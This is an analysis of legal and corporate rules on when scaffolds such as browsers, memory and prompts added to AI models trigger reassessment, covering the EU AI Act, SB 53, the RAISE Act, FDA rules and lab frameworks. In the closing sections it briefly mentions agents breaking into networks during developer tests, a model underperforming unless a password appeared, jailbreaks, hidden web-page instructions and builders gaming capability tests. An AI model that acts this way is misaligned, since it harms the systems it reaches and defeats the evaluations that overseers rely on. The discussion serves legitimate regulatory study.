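Under the amended Article 25(2), in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an original provider's help to a new provider can include technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. For instance, if a retailer adds video analysis to a vendor's recruitment tool, the vendor may have to explain where the tool is known to make mistakes and let the retailer test it.

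The exemption for original providers that clearly forbid changing their system into a high-risk one can help the maker of an office assistant, but not the vendor of a recruitment tool, because that tool is already high-risk. Read literally, the exemption means the whole paragraph doesn't apply, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. That can't be the purpose, since the same sentence says the original provider is therefore free of the duty to cooperate and hand over documents.

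The Act doesn't explain how a provider should express such a restriction. Schnurr wants guidance on its form and placement, and on whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards. A company that ignores the restriction and ranks job applicants with the assistant must carry out a conformity assessment without any right under Article 25(2) to the maker's documents. The company may be unable to show that the product complies, in which case it can't lawfully use the product for recruitment.

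Article 25(4) requires suppliers to a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies, so the developer of the language model inside a recruitment tool is now expressly covered. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads an open-weight model therefore needs a written agreement with its developer, which it may never have contacted.

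Scaffolds make such agreements difficult. An agent may choose which web services to use while running, and Schnurr points out that a search engine's operator may not know it has become an input to a high-risk system. Being free to use doesn't exempt a search engine, because the exemption requires an open-source licence. The nursing register seems unlikely to sign an agreement with every vendor whose tool reads its pages.

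Schnurr proposes applying Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. Each supplier would obtain information from its own suppliers. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use, unless they had knowingly accepted it. The proposal is workable, but the Act's text contains neither limit. It would also benefit large suppliers such as Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

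Parliament and Council amended both paragraphs in July 2026, after Schnurr's paper. They kept the exemption in Article 25(2) for providers that forbid high-risk use but did not add one to Article 25(4), which makes the proposal harder to defend as a reading of the current law. The omission may not have been deliberate, but a supplier would be unwise to assume that banning high-risk use ends its duties under both paragraphs.

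Schnurr also recommends that agreements cover both information the supplier sends unprompted and information the provider can request. The supplier should announce model updates and newly discovered faults, because the provider can't ask about changes it doesn't know about. The provider should be able to request logs during an investigation, since only it knows which ones it needs. These agreements matter for serious incidents because Article 73 doesn't oblige suppliers to help with an investigation. Without an agreement under Article 25(4), a provider that uses a model through an API may be unable to see what happened inside it.

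The clearest gap is in what modifiers must tell the original provider. For some kinds of system, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a general one a high-risk purpose, must register the result in an EU database. But as Schnurr notes, the Act doesn't appear to require the company to tell the original provider, which could lose its legal responsibility for that copy without knowing it. The original provider might keep sending updates that it has never tested with the modifier's browser or memory, and treat faults in the modified copy as evidence about its own product.

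Many modifiers will contact the original provider anyway, because they need documents for their conformity assessment. A company that has broken the provider's ban on high-risk use has reason not to, since it has no right to those documents under Article 25(2) and may lose access to the product if it admits the breach. Other companies won't realise that they have become providers. If Article 25(4) applies, the original provider would learn of the modification indirectly through the required written agreement, but only if the modifier tries to conclude one.

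Original providers could try to detect modifications themselves. The logs that Article 12 requires may help the provider of a high-risk system where it has access to them. The maker of a general assistant has no comparable duty to keep logs or monitor, and Schnurr doubts that a provider serving many customers through an API could follow every use. The simplest remedy is a contract that requires customers to report new tools, data sources and purposes before adopting them.

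## How other laws and company policies define the trigger

Suppose the developer in the opening example used more than 10^26 FLOP to train its model, which makes it a "frontier model" under the laws of California and New York. Someone then adds the browser, the code interpreter and the memory without changing the weights. The table shows who would have to act under several rules outside the AI Act. For the medical device rule, suppose also that the customer's product is a medical device.

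| Rule | Trigger | The model's developer adds the scaffold | A customer adds the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Depends largely on the developer's own test | Neither company has to report |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release of a covered model, then yearly review | Developer answers for the combination | Developer still answers for it, and the customer doesn't |
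| US medical device law | Significant change outside an authorised plan | No duty unless it makes the device | New submission if the change is significant and unplanned |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 to early 2026 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of other gains | Covered in the next assessment | Covered in the next assessment |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Mainly the calendar | Covered in the next report | Covered in the next report |
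| OpenAI's 2026 framework | Reason to think the earlier risk justification has failed | Update if risk materially increases | Possible under the general test |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI. The Act requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

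The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large frontier developer must explain in a published framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers therefore write their own test, but they must comply with the framework that contains it. Smaller frontier developers must also produce the report but don't have to publish a framework, so they may have no written test.

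The text of SB 53 supports arguments both for and against treating a scaffold as a modification. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which is close to the AI Act's definition of a *system*. Under SB 53's definition, a model sold with a browser could be a modified version of the model sold without one. But SB 53 also defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which treats combining and modifying as different acts. A developer could therefore defend a test that counts only changes to the weights. That defence would be weaker if the developer's published risk assessment had relied on the model having no internet access.

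The answer is clearer when a customer builds the scaffold. SB 53 binds only frontier developers, those who have trained or begun to train a frontier model and have used, or intend to use, the necessary compute themselves. The company with the office assistant hasn't trained a model, so it doesn't have to publish a report. The model's developer doesn't have to either, because it hasn't deployed a modified version.

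*More on SB 53*, a critique of the bill, raised the question "modified by whom?" The question is harder for a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the law adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that "the person has used", so a company that uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP probably isn't a frontier developer.

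Even a report that the law requires may contain no new risk assessment. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Only large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

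A large developer assessing this risk can't always leave out other companies' scaffolds. SB 53 excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to it. If a customer's unsupervised agent used the model's hacking capabilities to cause $2 billion in damage, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

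California may revise who falls under the law before it clarifies the trigger. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement doesn't cover "substantially modified".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a long amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original did not require a transparency report. The amendment added a requirement modelled on California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

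New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also sets the trigger at deployment of a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It doesn't define the phrase either, and it also requires large developers to describe their own test for it. It uses the same definition of a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that this definition excludes companies that only build applications on other developers' models, including through an API.

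A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the Act, and the department may adopt regulations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A regulation could fill the gap by specifying whether new tools or more inference compute can amount to a substantial modification.

Until then, the wording of a developer's own framework may decide whether it breaks the law. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose one developer's framework treats unsupervised internet access as a substantial modification, while another's counts only further training. If both launch the same browser tool without a report, the more cautious developer has clearly broken its framework,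 but the other has a defence.

### SB 1047 and models combined with other software

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with scaffolds more directly. It initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, and extended many of the developer's duties to "covered model derivatives". In the version that reached the governor, these included unmodified copies, copies with limited fine-tuning and "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software".

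The drafters clearly had tools in mind. In a committee analysis of an earlier version, the California State Assembly described a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples included "providing the model with access to tools or data" and integrating the model into other software.

The office assistant would fit the definition of a derivative most easily if its maker ran a separate copy of the weights. If the maker used an API instead, the copy would stay on the model developer's servers, but the definition didn't specify who had to hold the copy or do the combining.

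This would have widened the original developer's assessment before release. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That meant considering what the model could do in other companies' scaffolds. The developer would also have had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, but a customer connecting the model to a new browser would not by itself have required another assessment.

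SB 1047 would not have required a company that built a scaffold around another developer's model to assess the model, because the bill defined developers by the training they carried out. A company that modified another developer's model would have become a developer only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. As in the EU, building a scaffold would not have counted toward the compute threshold. Unlike the EU rules, SB 1047 expressly made the original developer responsible for foreseeable risks from combining the model with a scaffold.

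### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

US medical device law regulates the finished product. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is "consistent with a predetermined change control plan". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device, whereas in the EU the provider of a high-risk AI system often assesses its planned changes itself.

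The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Suppose a company sells software that reads a patient's hospital record and warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The company wants to connect the software later to laboratory results from other hospitals.

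The company would use the description of modifications to identify the new data source, explain how the software would use it and state the expected performance. It must also state whether the change will happen automatically and whether every hospital will receive the same version. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test the change. It covers data management, any retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for updating devices in use. For the sepsis software, the company might commit to testing the new version on 5,000 records and, before seeing the results, set a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alarms.

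The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks. If the plan contains several changes, the manufacturer must also consider their combined effect. For example, results from outside laboratories might help the software detect sepsis earlier, but an old result with the wrong date could delay a warning.

If the tests succeed, the company can make the planned connection without returning to the FDA. The plan doesn't authorise a version that misses the promised detection rate, or one that searches the open web, a source the plan never mentioned.

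If a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to apply the ordinary rules for modified devices, which don't always require a new submission. A device that entered the market through the common 510(k) route needs new clearance if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. Adding a web search that influences sepsis warnings would probably require new clearance, but adding a link to the hospital's staff directory probably wouldn't.

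This applies whether or not the model's weights change. The manufacturer is responsible because it controls the device, and the developer of a language model inside the device is responsible only if it is also the manufacturer.

### Anthropic's reassessment intervals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, once had numerical triggers. Under the version of October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed in this way. It treated either of two events as meeting that condition:

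- a gain in risk-relevant automated tests equivalent to four times the effective compute
- the accumulation of "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods"

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, the same amount of computation counts as twice the effective compute. Giving a model a browser or a memory doesn't increase its effective compute, because neither trains the model.

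The six-month trigger was meant to catch improvements that a compute measure misses, including better scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to convert such improvements into compute. The original 2023 policy required tests every three months, but Anthropic found that this schedule favoured frequent over thorough testing.

A calendar trigger applies regardless of who built the scaffold, but the reassessment may come late. If a customer published a much better scaffold two weeks after an assessment, the next assessment might be more than five months away. Anthropic tried to allow for this by requiring each assessment to forecast how much the results might improve with further training and elicitation before the next one.

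Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced these triggers with Risk Reports, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic assesses what its models can do, how they could cause harm and how well its safeguards work, and estimates the overall risk. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain how that model affects the analysis. Anthropic would normally not assess a new scaffold for an existing model until the next report.

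Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) distinguishes this voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company must follow under California's SB 53. It also proposes a federal law under which developers would update their published system cards "if models are substantially modified". The proposal gives no threshold for that phrase, so the federal law would have the same uncertainty as California's.

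### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a single document for both California and the EU. For models subject to the AI Act, it applies the Code of Practice's general test, under which OpenAI updates a Model Report if something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The framework's examples are serious incidents, further post-training that materially changes capabilities, and uses or integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk.

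If OpenAI connected one of its models to a new browser in its own product and this materially increased risk, the change would fit OpenAI's example about integrations. The examples don't include a customer's browser, whereas the Code refers more broadly to integrations into AI systems, whoever builds them. OpenAI's list isn't exhaustive, so a dangerous customer scaffold could still meet the general test, but the examples focus on changes that OpenAI makes itself.

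OpenAI's six-monthly check for its most capable models differs from the Code in a similar way. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The corresponding exemption in the Code also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. If a model gained access to thousands of company networks without becoming any better at hacking, OpenAI could skip an update under its own wording that the Code would still require.

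Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI gives scaffolds more weight. It treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound because better scaffolds may later bring out more capability. A model could also reach the highest of the framework's three risk tiers for cyberattacks because of what it can do with tools. That tier includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

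The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, but it contains no separate test for when a model is "substantially modified". Its criteria for updating a Model Report apply only to models subject to the AI Act, so they are a weak substitute for such a test, even though OpenAI treats Model Reports and California's transparency reports as the same document. If OpenAI adds a scaffold to a model offered only in the United States, the framework doesn't make clear whether California customers would get a new report.

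## Should a scaffold-only change trigger reassessment?

The AI Act and the California and New York laws usually don't require a company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model to assess the combination, unless the product is a high-risk system in the EU. For other products, whether an office assistant or an agent that hunts for security flaws, the model's provider has to deal with any systemic risk, and nobody has to assess the other risks.

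A new trigger could close this gap by requiring either the scaffold's builder to test its product or the original provider to retest its model. Several arguments against a trigger are good reasons to exempt the builder, but they have little bearing on whether the provider should have to retest.

### The case against a trigger

Scaffolds are common, and companies change them often. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late 2023. If each of those 18,000 changed a prompt or a tool once a month, and an official spent one working day reviewing each change, the 216,000 reviews a year would occupy about 1,000 full-time officials for this service alone. Williams and colleagues also warn that safety work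 could get worse if many more companies had to do it, because regulators would have less time for each case and there may not be enough qualified experts.

These numbers support a high threshold for reassessment, but they don't justify exempting scaffold-only changes entirely. Fine-tuning is common too, and the Commission dealt with that by counting only significant changes. Many scaffolds also resemble one another, so a single assessment of a popular browser tool could cover thousands of products. A threshold would still burden every builder with working out whether it has crossed it.

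The original provider can also anticipate much of what its customers will build, and signatories of the Code of Practice must already test for the uses they expect. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* defends duties for model developers using the principle, from the economic analysis of law, that the law should burden whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. A developer can add a safeguard once, which saves a thousand customers from each having to design their own.

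But sometimes the customer can avoid the harm most easily. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a retrieval system draws on the files of a nuclear oversight agency. The company that builds the system knows which files it has connected and can easily leave out the dangerous ones, whereas the model's developer may not know that the archive exists. Developers also can't foresee everything, as Land's combination of two companies' models showed.

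Opponents of a trigger can add that the law already deals with harmful products in other ways. Hacker and Holweg describe an assistant that helps technicians maintain machinery by looking up documents. If the documents are out of date, a worker could be injured. Retesting the model might not reveal the fault, because the tests would often compare the assistant's answers with the same outdated documents. Liability for injuries gives the company a reason to choose the right documents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, expressly covers software and AI.

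Liability has serious gaps, though. It applies only after someone has suffered harm, and Williams and colleagues point out that claimants may struggle to prove a developer was careless, because they know little about how the model works. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not discrimination or defamation, which national law has to address. A small company couldn't pay for a disaster that its agent had helped to cause, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent one.

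The last argument against a trigger is that a compute threshold gives companies certainty. A company can calculate its training compute before it starts, and one that only builds a scaffold knows its figure is zero. That certainty is valuable to a start-up without a legal department, even though the Commission's threshold is only indicative.

However, training compute is a poor measure of what a scaffold does. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of improvements made after a model's main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and methods of choosing among several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as each improvement. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have.

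By comparison, a modifier that just reaches the Commission's one-third threshold brings the total to 1.33 times the original compute. A scaffold could therefore have the effect of a fivefold increase in compute and still count as zero toward the threshold. The comparison is rough, because some of the improvements involved fine-tuning and a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Still, a company with an exact compute figure can know very little about its product.

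### The case for a trigger

Legislators designed the AI Act to match duties to risk, and a test based on weights can fail to do that. A company that gives a model tools for scanning and breaking into networks, then sells the agent to anyone who wants it, hasn't changed the weights. But it has raised the risk far more than a company that trains an adapter to write in its house style.

Companies and authorities can't observe risk directly, so any rule needs a measurable proxy. There is also little evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream changes "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The AlienChat case shows that a system prompt can contribute to harm, but not on the scale that systemic-risk rules address. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 were much more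 serious, but they happened in the developers' own tests. The limited evidence is a good reason to keep a trigger narrow, but a weaker reason to have none, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for a large cyberattack.

Some gains also appear only after release, when developers have finished their main tests. A provider can't test its model in a scaffold that nobody has invented yet, and the gains measured on ARC-AGI show that a new scaffold can greatly improve performance.

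But a discovery of this kind affects every copy of the model, so reassessing only the discoverer's product would make little sense. If one builder finds a way to make a model much better at writing malicious software, others may soon copy the method. The provider then has the greatest need to reassess, and the Code already requires its signatories to do so when they learn of something that undermines their earlier assessment. The builder could contribute more by telling the provider about the discovery than by assessing the model, but the Act doesn't require builders to tell providers.

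Supporters of a trigger can also point out that the system rules depend on listed purposes, and a system without one can still create systemic risk. An agent that looks for security flaws in other people's networks doesn't obviously have a purpose listed in Annex III, since most of those purposes involve decisions about people. It could still help someone attack a hospital. If its builder hasn't become a model provider, the systemic-risk rules don't apply to the builder either.

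On the other hand, systemic risk concerns the whole Union, and a builder with 200 customers can't measure risk on that scale. A narrower duty would be more realistic. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer could show that its version stays within the limits of the original provider's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, if the provider assumed in its safety case that a person would approve every network scan, the builder would have to show that its agent still waits for approval. This would cost much less than a full assessment, but it would work only if the provider told its customers what it had assumed.

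Finally, the original provider often can't see what other companies build with its model. Schnurr observes that even a provider with relatively few customers may have little visibility into how they use its system, and a provider that publishes its weights may know nothing. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that build on a model may also know little about how the provider made it, and could weaken a safeguard without realising it. The provider could monitor its customers more closely, but that might mean storing their conversations for long periods.

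These arguments support reassessment only for scaffold changes that the original provider hasn't covered and that could cause serious harm. They also suggest that the provider and the downstream developer should share the work, since neither knows enough to assess the model and scaffold together on its own.

### Avoiding a test based on weights

If only changes to the weights counted, companies would have a reason to get the same result another way. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", their term for conduct that complies with the AI Act's wording but defeats its purpose. In one of their examples, a deployer wants to adapt a high-risk system without becoming its provider, so it uses prompt-tuning instead of fine-tuning and argues that it hasn't made a substantial modification, even if the effect is the same. Yew and colleagues use "prompt-tuning"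 to mean guiding the model with ordinary text, which may include a few examples, while other researchers often use the term for training a soft prompt.

A bank that wants its credit-scoring system to treat self-employed applicants more strictly could fine-tune the model on 2,000 past decisions, or put 20 of those decisions in the system prompt with an instruction to follow them. The same applicants might be refused loans either way, but in the second case the bank could say it had only changed the prompt.

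Yew and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, not an observation. The bank's argument should fail because the definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on weights, but the bank may still try it because the definition is vague enough to argue over.

The tactic would work much better under a rule that did depend on training. Yew and colleagues don't apply their example to the Commission's one-third threshold, which few companies need to avoid because few come near it. Lowering the compute threshold to catch more fine-tuning would also push some companies towards scaffolds, which the threshold doesn't measure. Under the lower threshold in the Commission's April 2025 draft, for example, the customer in the earlier fine-tuning calculation could have tried to avoid becoming a provider by putting its best examples in a prompt.

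Companies would have a financial reason to switch. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. They also give a precedent from farming. The EU's rules on genetically modified organisms applied to the method used, so seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not technically count as genetically modified.

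A trigger that covered scaffolds would have loopholes too. A vendor could sell an agent without a code interpreter and publish instructions for adding one, so that each customer became the builder. Williams and colleagues describe a similar loophole for training, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids its main business to do. One solution they mention is to make whoever has economic control over the work responsible for it. Under the same principle, the vendor could be responsible for an interpreter that it clearly expected customers to add.

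### Duties for the provider or the builder

The main proposals differ in who would have to act and in what would show that a reassessment was necessary.

| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence | Cost to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream duties (Williams and colleagues) | Original model provider | Tests with likely modifications, and monitoring | No assessment, but possibly fewer permitted uses |
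| Targeted downstream duties (Williams and colleagues) | Builder of a potentially dangerous product | Altered safeguards, warnings or large capability gains | High for those covered, low for others |
| Compute and consequence scanning (Hacker and Holweg) | Company that modifies the model | Training compute and a structured review of possible harm | Moderate, and higher if the review finds a major risk |
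| Periodic review (Schnurr) | Most naturally, the provider of a high-risk system | Combined effect of updates since the last assessment | Recurring |
| Capability trigger | Builder, model provider or authority | Tests with and without the scaffold | High unless someone else supplies the tests |

Williams and colleagues explicitly count scaffolding as a modification. They recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance and ensure that any rules for model developers cover the risks of downstream modification. They recommend adding duties for downstream developers only if those measures prove insufficient.

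Some upstream measures, such as a limit on fine-tuning compute, would not help when a company only connects the model to a browser. It is more useful to test the model as an agent before release and to leave a safety margin for later improvements. A provider could also vet customers before giving them access to its most capable model. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

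This approach would spare small developers the cost of an assessment, but it could limit which tools they can use. A provider that is responsible for its customers' scaffolds may ban tools that it can't check, or allow only its own. Williams and colleagues warn that such restrictions could stifle innovation and entrench the power of large developers.

Their sketch of direct duties for downstream developers is much narrower than a general trigger. A developer could come within its scope only if it modified a model that was already subject to regulation. It would also have to meet one of these conditions:

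- It has intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
- It has other reasons to believe that its modification could have created an unacceptable risk.

Reasons for reassessment could include a warning from the original provider, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk domains, or heavy use of compute. The compute criterion was presumably meant for training, so a scaffold-only change would have to meet one of the others.

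The office assistant would normally fall outside this test because its builder didn't change the safeguards and a browser is an ordinary addition. The agent that breaks into networks would probably be covered, especially if the provider had warned customers against giving the model such tools. Its builder would have to register with an authority and show either that the agent doesn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that the builder has dealt with the risk, for example by confining the agent to a closed test network.

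The test has two weaknesses for scaffolds. It excludes products built on unregulated models, although Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could in theory become dangerous after enough improvement. It also relies on the builder's own judgement, so a builder that never looks for problems may have no reason to believe they exist. Written warnings from providers would help, because builders that received them would struggle to claim ignorance. The likely cost is uncertain, and Williams and colleagues list the economic effects of regulation among the questions for further research.

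### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a risk review. A company would count as a model provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major risk from its modification. The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection.

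Hacker and Holweg reject two simpler solutions. One would treat all fine-tuning as potentially substantial until thorough tests showed otherwise, which would be too expensive for many small companies. The other would rely on compute alone, which would miss small changes with large effects and doesn't work at all for retrieval, filters or system prompts. Their combined test gives these results:

| Change | Usual classification | When the result could differ |
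|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Insubstantial | The documents could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a nuclear or biological one |
| System prompt | Insubstantial | The prompt creates a major risk, for example by telling the model to produce hate speech or deceive people |
| Custom chatbot with its own prompts and memory | Insubstantial | It poses as a doctor or lawyer without safeguards, for example |
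| Jailbreaking that changes internal parameters | Substantial | The usual result even with little compute |
| Jailbreaking by prompt alone | Not expressly settled | Probably depends on the review |

Jailbreaking means getting around a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg include hostile prompts in their description of it, but they say only that jailbreaks typically count as substantial modifications if they change the model's internal parameters. They write that substantiality "generally presupposes" such a change, yet conclude that any change with a significant effect on risk should count. For a jailbreak that uses only text, their conclusion fits the purpose of the substantiality test better than the presupposition does, since someone who bypasses a safeguard gets the same dangerous answer whether they used a prompt or changed the parameters.

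The test covers scaffolds without requiring a full assessment of each one. The office assistant's builder could list what might happen if the browser read a hostile page or the memory mixed up two clients, and decide whether either created a major new risk from the model. The builder would need some technical knowledge but not a laboratory for testing bioweapons risks. According to their abstract, Hacker and Holweg also propose simpler compliance options for small and medium-sized companies, which would remain liable for harm.

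One problem with the test is that improvements can outweigh a serious new danger. Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as insubstantial if it improved the model on several kinds of risk and worsened only one, provided that the improvements mattered most for the intended purpose. Adding a browser to an assistant might make its answers more accurate and up to date while exposing it to hidden instructions on web pages. A company could treat this change as insubstantial even though it had created a serious security weakness.

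The duties that follow from crossing the threshold also suit scaffolds poorly. Hacker and Holweg reserve the duties of Article 55 for changes that affect systemic risk, so the maker of a chatbot that poses as a doctor would probably owe only the ordinary duties of a model provider. Those duties are designed for models and wouldn't set a standard for how safely the chatbot had to answer patients, even though the risk that triggered them came from the product.

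Their legal argument is uncertain as well. They extend Article 25, which concerns high-risk systems, to general-purpose models by analogy, and they acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. Even if courts accepted the analogy, some companies that used a modified model only in-house might avoid the duties. Schnurr notes that Recital 97 exempts some internal uses of a provider's own model. The exemption doesn't apply if the model carries systemic risk, if the use affects people's rights, or if it is essential to a product or service for others.

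Hacker and Holweg's proposal for shared testing is easier to adopt. The model's developer would test the original model in a general setting, and the company that adapts it would test the result in its intended setting. If something went wrong, the companies could run the same test on both versions to find the source. This should be fairly simple for a scaffold, because the builder can switch off the browser and run the test again. The companies would still need to work together to investigate faults that arise only when the model and scaffold are combined.

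### Periodic review of small changes

A trigger applied to each update separately can miss gradual change. Suppose a recruitment tool receives ten prompt updates in a year, and each one lowers its accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point. The vendor might reasonably dismiss every update as minor, but the tool would end the year five percentage points less accurate for that group.

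Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic reassessment of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The provider would be the obvious party to do this. It could rerun the tests from the last conformity assessment on the current version, compare the results and check its record of changes for anything the tests don't cover. It would need a new conformity assessment only if the combined changes were substantial.

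Schnurr's proposal appears in a paper published by the think tank CERRE, as part of a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to. CERRE states that the companies are not responsible for the paper's contents. Companies that constantly update their products would benefit from Schnurr's general rule that routine changes should stay outside the regime. The periodic review would create more work for them, so their support is less reason to doubt that part of the proposal.

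Schnurr accepts that regulators would have to weigh the benefits against the extra burden. A fixed yearly review would be relatively expensive for a small vendor that had made two minor changes, while a large vendor could spread the cost over many customers. A review after a set number of changes, or after any change to the system's tools, would match the cost more closely to the need for review.

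The proposal would help only with high-risk systems, because other products usually have no assessed version to compare with. The office assistant could gain a browser, a code interpreter, memory and access to the company's bank account over two years without a review. Legislators could use the first released version as the baseline, but they would then have to introduce new testing requirements for these products.

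### Capability tests

A capability trigger would depend on what the model can do inside the scaffold. An assessor would run the model with and without the scaffold and require a fuller assessment if performance on dangerous tasks rose by more than a set amount. Prompting and fine-tuning that had the same effect would be treated the same way, which would remove the incentive in Yew and colleagues' example.

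However, the builder would have to test its product to find out whether it needed further testing, and even that first test could be expensive. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks alone and 30 of 100 with a scaffold. If the two runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 400 tasks and the same success rates, it would do so about one time in a thousand. At the $38.99 per task that Land's scaffold cost on ARC-AGI-2, running 400 tasks once would cost about $15,600, not including the cost of checking results or testing a second version.

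Companies could also influence the results. Yew and colleagues expect some developers to engage in "benchmark shopping", choosing tests that make their models look less capable. They also describe research in which a model performed differently on a benchmark depending on whether the prompt contained a password. A builder could do something similar without training anything, by switching off its best tool during the test.

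An authority could reduce both problems by choosing the tasks and requiring tests on the version that customers receive. The model's provider is better placed than most small builders to run tests on weapons or cyberattacks, since it may already have the experts and the restricted material. The provider could offer a short screening test for unusual scaffolds and carry out a full assessment only when the result was well above its earlier results. The builder wouldn't have to design a test for biological weapons, but it would have to describe its tools accurately and might pay for the computation.

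This arrangement gives the provider a lot of power over its customers, some of which may be competitors. A small company might not want to send the design of its agent to a developer that sells its own agents, so it would need the option of using an independent laboratory or a public body instead. Someone who builds an agent privately with downloaded weights could still ignore the procedure, and the authorities would probably learn of it only from a publication, a complaint or an incident.
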